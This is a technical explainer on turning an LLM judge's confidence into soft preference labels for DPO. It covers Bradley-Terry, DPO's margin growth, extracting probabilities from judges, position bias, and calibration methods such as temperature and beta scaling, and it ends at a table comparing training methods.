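# Using a judge's confidence as soft preference labels in offline preference optimization

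## Preference pairs, DPO and what a hard label leaves out

Offline preference optimization trains a language model on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. Each entry holds a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer is better. Training makes the model more likely to produce the better answer relative to the worse one. "Offline" means that the model generates no new answers for comparison during training. The model being trained is called the policy. Training compares it with the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training began.

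People originally made the comparisons, but now other models make most of them. A model used this way is called a judge. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training (the stages that follow a model's initial training on text), Lambert observes that most recent recipes take their preferences from a strong language model. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes more than 200,000 pairs judged by a frontier language model.

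*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes building preference pairs from the answers of 24 models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. A judge rated each answer from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so a rating could be a fraction such as 3.7. For each prompt, the answer with the highest overall rating became "chosen" and the lowest-rated became "rejected", which gave 245,898 pairs.

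The training loss used only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", not the ratings, so a pair rated 4.8 against 1.2 would be treated the same as a pair rated 3.1 against 3.0. A label that records the winner but no degree of confidence is called a hard label. Near-ties like the second pair are rare when each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-rated answers from a wide pool. A dataset with only two answers per prompt, both from the same model, can't avoid near-ties this way.

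A soft label instead records the judge's probability, p, that answer 1 is better than answer 2. If answer 1 is always the one the judge prefers, p lies between 0.5 and 1.

### From rewards to a loss on pairs

To train on comparisons one needs a link between "how good" and "how often preferred". The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a reward r, a single number for its quality, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

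P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Its inverse turns a probability p into a reward difference, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds of p. Using reward differences restricts which preferences the model can represent. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A has to beat C at 9 to 1, but actual readers' preferences need not follow this rule.

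The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses this link in two stages. It first fits a reward model to the comparisons. Then it trains the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model; a setting called beta (β) fixes the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both stages. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the second stage has a known exact solution:

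π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solve the equation for r, subtract the reward of answer 2 from that of answer 1, and Z cancels. What remains is the implicit margin:

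h = β · [ log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ]

So the policy's own probabilities already define a reward difference, and Bradley-Terry turns it into a predicted preference, σ(h). DPO looks for the policy under which the recorded winners are most probable, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

−log σ(h)

When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so h = 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step raises the log-probability of answer 1 and lowers that of answer 2, in proportion to a weight, 1 − σ(h), which is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. The weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to about 0.05 by h = 3, and rises toward 1 if the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

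Beta sets how large a change in relative probability corresponds to a given change in reward. At β = 0.1, one unit of h requires answer 1 to become e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier relative to answer 2 than it was under the reference model. Small changes to each token's probability can compound to a ratio this large because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens. Values of beta from different recipes are often not comparable. For example, Apertus 1.5 used β = 25 in its offline stage, where the loss divides log-probabilities by answer length, and β = 0.1 in a later online stage, where the policy kept generating new answers for a judge to score.

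DPO became popular because it needs no sampling or separate reward model and takes only a few lines of code. It is no longer the method of choice for the strongest models. Lambert says it can produce a solid model but not the best one, though he lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as recent models that still use some form of it. In one Apertus 1.5 comparison from a shared starting point, offline DPO barely changed the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1.

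### A loss with no stopping point

Take three invented pairs, all with β = 0.1.

In the clear pair, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Answer 1 gives Canberra, answer 2 gives Sydney, and the judge puts p at 0.95. In the leaning pair, a user asks why the sky is blue. Answer 1 is three plain sentences, answer 2 is a full page with an equation, and p is 0.70. In the near-tie, a user asks for a polite email declining an invitation. The two drafts differ by a few words, and p is 0.52.

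If the policy were to reproduce the judge's confidence exactly, h would have to equal the log-odds of p:

| Pair | p | h at which σ(h) = p | Growth in answer 1's probability relative to answer 2's | DPO weight left at that h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 2.94 | about 6 trillion times | 0.05 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.85 | about 4,800 times | 0.30 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.08 | about 2.2 times | 0.48 |

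With hard labels, the loss doesn't include the judge's confidence. All three pairs have the same label, that answer 1 won, and all start at a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.31 at h = 1, 0.05 at h = 3 and 0.007 at h = 5. It never reaches zero, so increasing h always lowers it further. For the near-tie, the last column of the table shows that DPO is still pushing at almost full strength when the policy reaches the margin that matches the judge's confidence. It goes on to separate two nearly identical emails as far as it separates Canberra from Sydney.

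Under Bradley-Terry, disagreement among labels keeps h finite. Suppose a hundred people had each labeled the leaning pair, 70 for answer 1 and 30 for answer 2, and all hundred labels went into training. The 70 would push h up with a total strength of 70 · (1 − σ(h)), the 30 would push it down with 30 · σ(h), and the two would balance at σ(h) = 0.70. A typical preference dataset has only one label per pair, so there is no opposing label to limit h. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with a true preference of 0.8. After one or a few labels, the observed frequency can easily be 1. Fitting Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite reward difference, and the best policy on that data gives the loser zero probability whatever the value of beta. They argue that RLHF suffers less because its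 reward model, in practice, never fits the data that closely.

When people provide the labels, disagreement across similar pairs can limit how strong a preference the policy learns. If 52% of readers prefer the slightly longer email, about 480 of a thousand such pairs will be labeled the other way, and a policy that generalizes will learn a mild preference. But a judge's hard label usually comes from applying a threshold to its confidence, not from sampling. If the judge consistently gives the longer email a probability of 0.52, all thousand labels will favor it, and the policy will learn a strong preference from a slight one.

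*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that the DPO loss can drive margins to infinity. The paper considers a dataset of disjoint pairs, in which no answer appears twice, and a policy flexible enough to have a separate parameter for every answer. The total loss is then a sum of one term per pair, each term depends only on that pair's margin h, and the policy can change each h independently. Each term keeps falling as its h grows, so every optimal policy has infinite margins. This holds for any beta above zero, although beta can slow the margins' growth.

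An infinite margin requires the rejected answer's probability to go to zero, but the preferred answer's probability only has to stay above zero. The optimal policies therefore include some that give almost no probability to the preferred answers and put nearly all of it on text that appears nowhere in the data. For a finite example, suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 20 and that of the rejected answer falls by 70. At β = 0.1, the margin is 5 and the loss is only 0.007, even though the preferred answer has become about 500 million times less likely.

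This setting is idealized. Real policies share parameters across answers, and real runs stop early; Apertus 1.5 went through its offline data once. Fisch and colleagues reply that having one label per pair and billions of parameters brings real training closer to their assumption than one might think. They also analyze a toy policy that ignores word order and find that the preferred answer loses probability faster when the two answers are more alike, which is bad for pairs like the two emails. The milder form of the problem occurs in practice. Lambert shows a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen answers can drift down.

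Another weakness is that h measures only the change from the reference model, not which answer the reference model favored or by how much. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that a policy can satisfy DPO's objective and still prefer the worse answer. Suppose the reference model favors answer 2, the worse one, by 40 units of log-probability. Training to h = 3 at β = 0.1 shifts the balance by 30. The loss falls to 0.05, but the policy still favors answer 2 by 10. This complicates the case for soft labels, because a hard label would eventually push the policy past the remaining 10, while a loss that stops at a finite margin might leave the order wrong permanently.

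### Two meanings of "70% sure"

Before using p in a loss, one has to decide what it is the probability of. For the leaning pair, 0.70 could mean that 70 out of 100 readers would prefer the three sentences and 30 would prefer the page, with no reader mistaken. It could also mean that one answer really is better, for example because the equation is either right or wrong, and that a label for this pair is reversed 30% of the time. The probability of a reversed label is the flip rate, epsilon (ε).

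Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one answer to the other. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also starts from a split in people's preferences, and treats flipped labels as a separate source of noise. If a share q of people prefer answer 1 and labels flip at rate ε, then answer 1 wins a fraction q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε of the recorded labels. A recorded fraction of 0.70 is equally consistent with q = 0.70 and no flips, q = 0.90 and ε = 0.25, or q = 1 and ε = 0.30, so we can't determine q from that fraction alone.

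Most disagreement between human annotators comes from differences in taste. Xu, Santosh and Plank (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025) distinguish annotation error, where a label is given for an invalid reason such as a misread instruction, from legitimate variation between people, and they criticize preference datasets for routinely collapsing both into a single label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that they reviewed by hand, differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

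In the same study, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority votes from MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice. The average was still 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual annotation lowered the two averages to 0.67 and 0.58. When each pair has several annotators, the vote share itself can also be used as p, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does for four datasets.

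A judge's 0.70 isn't a count of votes, so it may reflect both disagreement among readers and the judge's own chance of error. On questions of tone or length, disagreement seems the more natural reading. On a mathematics problem with a single correct result, the 30% is more likely the chance of error. Loss functions rightly treat the two cases differently. If readers really split 70 to 30, the policy should stop near h = 0.85. If answer 1 is simply right and the labels are unreliable, stopping there leaves the policy's preference for it too weak, and the loss should try to correct for flipped labels instead. In both cases, the score is useful only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that answer 1 turns out to be preferred in about 70% of the pairs it labels 0.70.

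### Where p can enter the loss

The judge's confidence p can serve as the training target, replacing the 1 implied by a hard label, so that training moves σ(h) toward p and no further. It can also correct for label noise, in which case the loss uses 1 − p as the flip rate and subtracts the average effect of reversed labels. It can determine each pair's weight, so that clear pairs count almost fully and near-ties count very little. Finally, it can set a margin, which is either a value that h should match or a minimum that h should exceed. This margin is the difference between the judge's scores, which equals the log-odds of p under Bradley-Terry.

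For the two emails, a target of 0.52 pulls h back to 0.08 whenever training on other pairs moves it, while a weight near zero does little to correct such changes.

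## How a judge's verdict becomes a probability

All of these losses need p, but a judge that compares two answers normally just writes which one is better. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to get a probability: reading the probabilities the judge assigned to the words of its verdict, asking repeatedly and counting the votes, or asking the judge to state a number. If the judge is a reward model, the logistic function turns its two scores into a probability. The same judge can give 0.70 for a pair by one method and 0.99 by another.

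### Verdict tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it knows. To use this, one writes a prompt that contains the question and the two answers, marked (1) and (2), and stops just short of the verdict, for example at "The more preferable output is:". The log-probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)" as the next token, s₁ and s₂, then give

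p = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

Dividing by the sum removes the probability that went to other continuations, such as "Both".

Judges often favor the answer in a particular position, regardless of its content. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether a judge could replace human labelers in RLHF. They showed Google's PaLM 2 models pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. The standard remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities it gives each answer.

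Here is the leaning pair, with invented log-probabilities:

| Order shown | Log-probability of "(1)" | Log-probability of "(2)" | Probability for the three plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences first | −0.16 | −2.15 | 0.88 |
| Full page first | −0.78 | −0.70 | 0.52 |

The average is p = 0.70, which gives h = 0.85. The first order alone would have given p = 0.88 and h = 2.0.

It's better to average the judge's probabilities across the two orders and then pick a winner than to pick a winner in each order and combine the verdicts. If the judge gives one of the two emails 0.80 when it comes first and 0.24 when it comes second, each email wins once and the verdicts tie. The average is 0.52, which still records a slight preference for that email. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using Llama-3.1-8B,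 a small open model, as a judge that could also call a tie. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the most likely verdict from each order and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first.

Averaging probabilities is a convention that doesn't follow from Bradley-Terry. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, averaging the log-odds cancels it exactly. For the leaning pair, that gives 0.74 instead of 0.70, a small difference. But if the two orders give 0.99 and 0.40, averaging the probabilities gives about 0.70, while averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.89. Both Lee and colleagues and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* average probabilities, which pulls pairs with conflicting verdicts toward 0.5.

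### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

Verdict probabilities have been used as training targets since at least Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). A judge read a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, then chose the less harmful reply, (A) or (B). The normalized probabilities of the two answers became the targets for a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning. When the judge answered immediately, these soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. The researchers suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated.

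They also tried letting the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. The probabilities then came out close to 0% or 100%, and the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. To counter this, the team clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, but they chose 40% to 60% because it helped more.

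A clamp that tight doesn't recover the judge's original uncertainty. If reasoning has pushed all three example pairs to 0.99, the clamp sets them all to 0.60, so Canberra against Sydney gets the same label as the two emails. The clamp limits the target reward difference for any pair to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but it works like a hard label with a cap, which is close to label smoothing. Its success is evidence that weaker labels helped, but gives little evidence about whether the judge's confidence in individual pairs was useful.

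The collapse happens because the reasoning usually contains the verdict already. Suppose the judge reasons about the two sky answers many times, and 70% of its write-ups favor the three-sentence answer. After each write-up, the verdict token only repeats the conclusion, so the favored answer gets a probability of about 0.99. The average probability for the three-sentence answer over all write-ups is 0.7 · 0.99 + 0.3 · 0.01, or about 0.70. But a pipeline that uses a single write-up gets either 0.99 or 0.01, because the judge's uncertainty is in which answer the reasoning will favor, and that is settled before the verdict.

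*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that reasoning usually made models more accurate at answering questions about images, but made their answer probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one example, a model measures an object as 3 inches when the right answer is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as its reasoning converges on it. The length of the reasoning didn't explain the worse separation, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. The effect was larger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to. This is a concern for current judges because the strongest models now reason by default.

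Wang and colleagues measured the spread of a judge's verdict distribution, which for a two-way choice is the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.46 at p = 0.70 and 0 at p = 1. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average spread was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. This means that at most about 14% of its verdicts without reasoning, and less than 0.5% with it, could have been at p = 0.70 or closer to 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts were much more spread out, averaging 0.318 without reasoning and 0.215 with it.

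Whether a judge should skip the reasoning depends on the judge. In pairwise comparisons on RewardBench, with averaged probabilities, GPT-4o was more accurate without reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with it (74.2% against 68.6%). Lee and colleagues found that reasoning raised their judge's agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with a basic prompt, and that agreement was 78.0% with reasoning and a detailed prompt. They trained one policy on labels from the basic prompt without reasoning and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. The second prompt was also more detailed, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone, but picking the right winner slightly more often may matter more than a wider spread of confidence.

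Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on soft labels, such as 0.6 and 0.4, throughout this work. Wang and colleagues point out that Lee's team didn't compare soft labels with labels taken from the judge's text alone.

### Vote shares

Sampling the judge several times shows how much its verdict varies, which a single write-up can't show. If 7 of 10 samples favor the three sentences, p is 0.7. This also works when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare 9,500 pairs of candidate rules for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program. It judged each pair ten times, and they used the votes to estimate its uncertainty.

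Ten votes give only a rough estimate of the judge's preference. If the judge's true rate of preferring one email over the other is 0.52, ten votes will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The winning share is also biased upward, because whichever answer gets more votes becomes answer 1. For the emails, it would average about 0.62. Near-ties therefore look clearer than they are, and only more samples can fix this. Each sample requires another call to the judge, or two if one also swaps the order.

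If the judge gives its verdict immediately, reading the token probabilities is better than sampling verdicts, which only estimates the same number with added noise. Sampling is more useful when the judge reasons before answering. In experiments by Welch and colleagues, agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable under reasoning and often improved, while the token probabilities got worse.

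Lee and colleagues had less success with a method similar to voting, in which they sampled 16 write-ups per pair and averaged the verdict probabilities that followed. Agreement with people on summaries was 78.0% with a single write-up generated by choosing the most likely token at every step. Averaging lowered it to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with larger drops when sampling was more random. Four write-ups did about as well as 16. One explanation they offer is that random sampling produces worse reasoning. However, they measured only how often the judge picked the same winner as people, so the averaged probabilities could still have been better at telling clear pairs from doubtful ones.

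Taking more samples can't expose a bias that all of them share. If a judge always prefers the longer email, that email will win ten votes out of ten. Varying the prompt or the judge helps more, as long as the judges don't share the bias. *Constitutional AI* drew one of its 16 principles at random for each comparison and found that this made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

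### Stated numbers

Asking the judge to write down its confidence takes one call and no access to probabilities. But the number is generated text, and nothing ties it to how often the judge would make the same choice again. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models solving problems picked their confidence from a list of levels. They picked the top level significantly more often on the same problems when the researchers changed the surrounding context. These models were rating their own solutions, not comparing answers, but a judge's stated confidence could well change just as easily.

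Papers sometimes use "verbalized confidence" for something else. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it for a verdict-token method in which the model, after reasoning, answers whether its solution is correct, and the confidence is the normalized probability of "yes" against "no". Welch and colleagues tested a similar yes-or-no question and got mixed results once the models reasoned.

A judge can also score each answer separately, but using only the stated scores loses information when they tie. Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 9. Both answers had the same most likely score in 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. A finer scale, from 1 to 99, still produced ties in 20% and 24% of pairs. For the pairs tied on the nine-point scale, a probability-weighted average score, like the one in Apertus 1.5, picked the right winner 72% and 69% of the time. One can compute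 p from the two score distributions as the chance that a score drawn for answer 1 beats a score drawn for answer 2, counting ties as half.

### Reward-model scores

A reward model already outputs a score for each answer, so we can compute p = σ(score₁ − score₂). If the three-sentence answer scores 2.10 and the full-page answer scores 1.25, the judge margin is 0.85 and p is 0.70. Kim and colleagues used the reward model Eurus-7B to get probabilities this way for their experiments on a general-purpose dataset. The model scores each answer separately, so there is no order to swap and no verdict that written reasoning could reveal in advance.

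The weakness of this conversion is that the probability depends on the unit of the score. If the reward model was trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, a difference of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, at least on data like its training data. Scores from other sources may not have this property. The logistic function turns the two pairs of ratings from the first section, 4.8 against 1.2 and 3.1 against 3.0, into 0.97 and 0.52. If the judge had used a scale with numbers twice as large, the same opinions would give 0.999 and 0.55. The ranking of pairs by confidence would stay the same, but the target margins would double in a loss that uses p as a target. Someone has to choose the scale, ideally by checking it against known preferences.

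### Where the labels pile up

Soft labels can only change training if many of them differ from hard labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* used PaLM 2-L to relabel three widely used datasets, Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (conversations). It computed the labels from the verdict tokens, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. Most labels fell either between 0.95 and 1 or between 0.50 and 0.55. Moderate labels were scarce, although Harmless had more of them.

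Order averaging would produce this pattern if the individual verdicts were nearly certain. Two verdicts of 0.99 for the same answer average to 0.99, but if the judge favors whichever answer is in a particular position, verdicts of 0.99 and 0.01 average to 0.50. The prompts are consistent with this explanation, though the paper doesn't test it. Those for TL;DR and Helpful asked for a rationale first, while the one for Harmless, whose labels have a longer tail, didn't. If the explanation is right, many labels near 0.5 are averages of two confident, contradictory verdicts, rather than cases where the judge rated the two answers as about equal.

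To get moderate labels, the researchers built pairs of more closely matched answers. They took the winning answer from each original pair and paired it with a new answer from PaLM 2-L, which gave about 93,000 pairs for TL;DR, 44,000 for Helpful and 42,000 for Harmless. They added about 60,000 pairs of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a movie, with one plan in each pair written by a person and the other by the model. The labels were then more spread out, and in some datasets they peaked between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers also made two more versions of the plans data by selecting pairs by label, for example by removing those at 0.8 or above.

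On the original pairs, using p as the target changes the push on each pair from DPO's 1 − σ(h) to p − σ(h). At the start of training, a label of 0.975 therefore gives a push of 0.475, only 5% less than a hard label. Later, the soft label's push reaches zero as h nears 3.7, but by then the hard label's push is down to 0.025. For a label of 0.52, the starting push is 0.02, which is 25 times weaker than with a hard label. When a dataset's labels fall into two groups, most of the early difference therefore comes from the group near 0.5. A simpler method, keeping hard labels and dropping every pair on which the two orders disagree, might capture a good part of the benefit. The proposed loss, which weights pairs by confidence, did gain less over its rivals on the original pairs than on the closer ones.

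## Measuring and correcting the judge's calibration

Labels that are well spread between 0.5 and 1 can still be wrong as probabilities. To check them, one needs some pairs for which people, or an answer key, have already settled which answer is better. Suppose a judge has labeled 100 such pairs, and for each pair one reader has chosen the better answer. In this invented case the judge uses only the three confidence levels of the example pairs:

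| Judge's p | Pairs | Reader chose answer 1 | Observed share | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.138 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| 0.52 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.250 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed share, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. Here it is 0.4 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.02 = 0.084, so the judge is overconfident by about eight percentage points. A real judge gives many values of p, so one first sorts the pairs into bins, usually ten, and the result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries.

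ECE doesn't measure resolution. The readers chose answer 1 in 68 of the 100 pairs, so a judge that assigned answer 1 a probability of 0.68 in every pair would have an ECE of zero, but its labels wouldn't distinguish clear pairs from doubtful ones.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score takes resolution into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the reader chose answer 1 and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.95, a correct verdict scores 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025, and the average over the 40 pairs in the top row is 0.138. Over all 100 pairs, the score is 0.205. The judge that always answers 0.68 has a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score of 0.218.

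Log loss is the average of −log of the probability the judge gave to the answer the reader chose. The loss for a wrong verdict is 3.0 at p = 0.95 and 6.9 at p = 0.999, with no upper limit, while the Brier score is never more than 1. Both are proper scoring rules, so a judge gets the best average score by giving the true probability.

### Whose choice counts as correct

All three measures compare p with a label, so the kind of label determines which of the two meanings of "70% sure" they test. If each label is the choice of one randomly drawn reader, the measures test p as a share of readers.

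Many datasets keep only the majority vote. If 70% of readers prefer answer 1, it wins a five-reader majority about 84% of the time. A judge that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.70 would look underconfident against these majority labels, and correcting it to match them would make it overstate how much readers agree. Individual votes are a better test if the policy should reflect the split among readers.

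Checked results, such as the answers to mathematics problems, can be used to test whether p matches the judge's chance of being right. A judge can easily be well calibrated on matters of fact and badly calibrated on matters of taste, or the reverse, so it makes sense to test the two separately.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides the log-odds of every label p by the same number T, called the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability with the logistic function. A T above 1 pulls all labels toward 0.5. One tries different values of T on the labeled pairs and keeps the one with the lowest log loss.

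For the 100 pairs above, the best T is about 1.74. It changes confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52 to 0.84, 0.62 and 0.51, and lowers ECE from 0.084 to 0.012. This overstates the improvement because ECE is measured on the same pairs used to fit T, so a fair test would use different pairs.

In a loss that trains h to match the log-odds of p, this correction lowers the clear pair's target from 2.94 to 1.69 and the leaning pair's from 0.85 to 0.49. Multiplying beta by 1.74 without changing the labels would have the same effect on the best policy. Someone who tunes beta for such a loss may therefore be correcting the judge's overconfidence without knowing it.

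T is a single number, so estimating it takes few labels, but 100 labeled pairs are too few for a precise estimate. With 100 pairs like those in the table, the 95% range for T runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. With 1,000 pairs, it narrows to roughly 1.5 to 2.1.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) fitted a scale of this kind for eight judges. Each judge graded two answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and the score gap was the average difference. Kargi and Salinas then chose the multiplier k for which σ(k · gap) best predicted human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. The fitted k ranged from 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5-27B. A one-point gap therefore gives a probability of 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.65 for Qwen3.5-27B, while the unscaled logistic function would give 0.73 for both.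 For Qwen3-32B, the best calibrated of the eight, the fitted scale cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.03.

Kargi and Salinas excluded tie votes when fitting k, so their p is the share among people who picked a side. They used the probabilities to rate models, not to train a policy. Replacing hard labels with calibrated ones reduced the average error in a model's rating from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. They advise rechecking the scale when the prompts or the models change.

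Temperature scaling can't change which answer the judge prefers or which of two pairs gets the higher confidence. If the judge gives a confidence of 0.90 to both the Canberra and Sydney pair and the pair of emails, the two pairs will still have the same soft label after scaling.

### Beta calibration

An overconfident judge may be reasonable near 0.6 and far too sure near 1. No single T fits both ends. Beta calibration uses three numbers, a, b and c:

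corrected p = σ(a · log p + b · log(1 − p) + c)

One fits a, b and c by running an ordinary logistic regression on log p and log(1 − p) over the labeled pairs, where a and b are the respective coefficients and c is the intercept. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the correction leaves p unchanged. Setting b = −a and c = 0 gives temperature scaling, with a = 1/T. When a and b can differ in size, the correction can be strong for p near 1 and mild for p near 0.5.

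Swapping the two answers in a pair turns p into 1 − p, so the corrected value should also turn into one minus itself. Only b = −a with c = 0 guarantees this, which reduces the correction to temperature scaling. If the judge's favorite is always labeled answer 1, this constraint is unnecessary because p never falls below 0.5. But then a perfect tie may no longer come out at 0.5 unless c = (a + b) · log 2.

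*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that beta calibration needs only about 30 labels. The experiments combined the verdicts of 38 to 174 judges, depending on the benchmark, into one probability per pair, and compared keeping every judge with keeping only the most accurate few. Without calibration, keeping a few was better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, log loss was 1.22 with all 38 judges and 0.50 with the best three. Always predicting 0.5 would have given 0.69. The combining formula adds the judges' log-odds as if their mistakes were independent, so when many judges make similar mistakes, the combined probability ends up close to 0 or 1.

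After beta calibration the order reversed, and keeping all the judges gave a lower log loss than keeping the best five. The loss was 0.016 with all the judges and 0.019 with the best five on JudgeBench, and 0.006 and 0.013 respectively on RewardBench 2.

These last figures are hard to trust. In one version of the JudgeBench experiment, calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, but a formula that only adjusts one number per pair adds no information about which answer is right. It could raise accuracy that far if nearly every correct answer was on the same side of its pair, because fitting the formula would then make it favor that side every time. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would also explain why 30 labels seemed to be enough. Until someone repeats the experiment with the sides shuffled, using a few hundred labels is safer.

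Li's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those results. If judges make independent mistakes and their accuracies are known, adding a judge can't worsen the best achievable log loss. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its verdicts can be reversed.

Li also tested whether weighting comparisons by outside signs of difficulty or reliability helps, such as the annotator's command of English or the number of reviews an answer received. The paper reports no measurable difference on six datasets of subjective preferences. On four of them, the most promising signal changed log loss by 0.0002 or less. For the other two, UltraFeedback and the original Chatbot Arena data, the results table reports only that weighting hurt. This null result does not show whether weighting pairs by the judge's own p improves DPO, because the signals came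 from outside the judge and the paper estimates probabilities from judges without training a policy.

### Why training makes judges overconfident

Most judges are language models whose last stage of training was reinforcement learning or DPO, and both can push a model's probabilities toward 0 or 1. In the leaning pair, 70% of readers prefer answer 1. Suppose training gives the judge a reward of 1 when its verdict matches a reader's choice and 0 when it doesn't. A judge that picks answer 1 with probability 0.70 gets an average reward of 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.58, while a judge that always picks answer 1 gets 0.70. Training therefore moves the judge's probability for answer 1 toward 1, although 30% of readers prefer answer 2.

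Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that this is a general difference between training methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example outputs, fits its probabilities to the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of any output that earns slightly more reward than average, and DPO keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. To test this, they trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured each trained model's confidence on seven tasks. AUROC, which measures resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

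| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |

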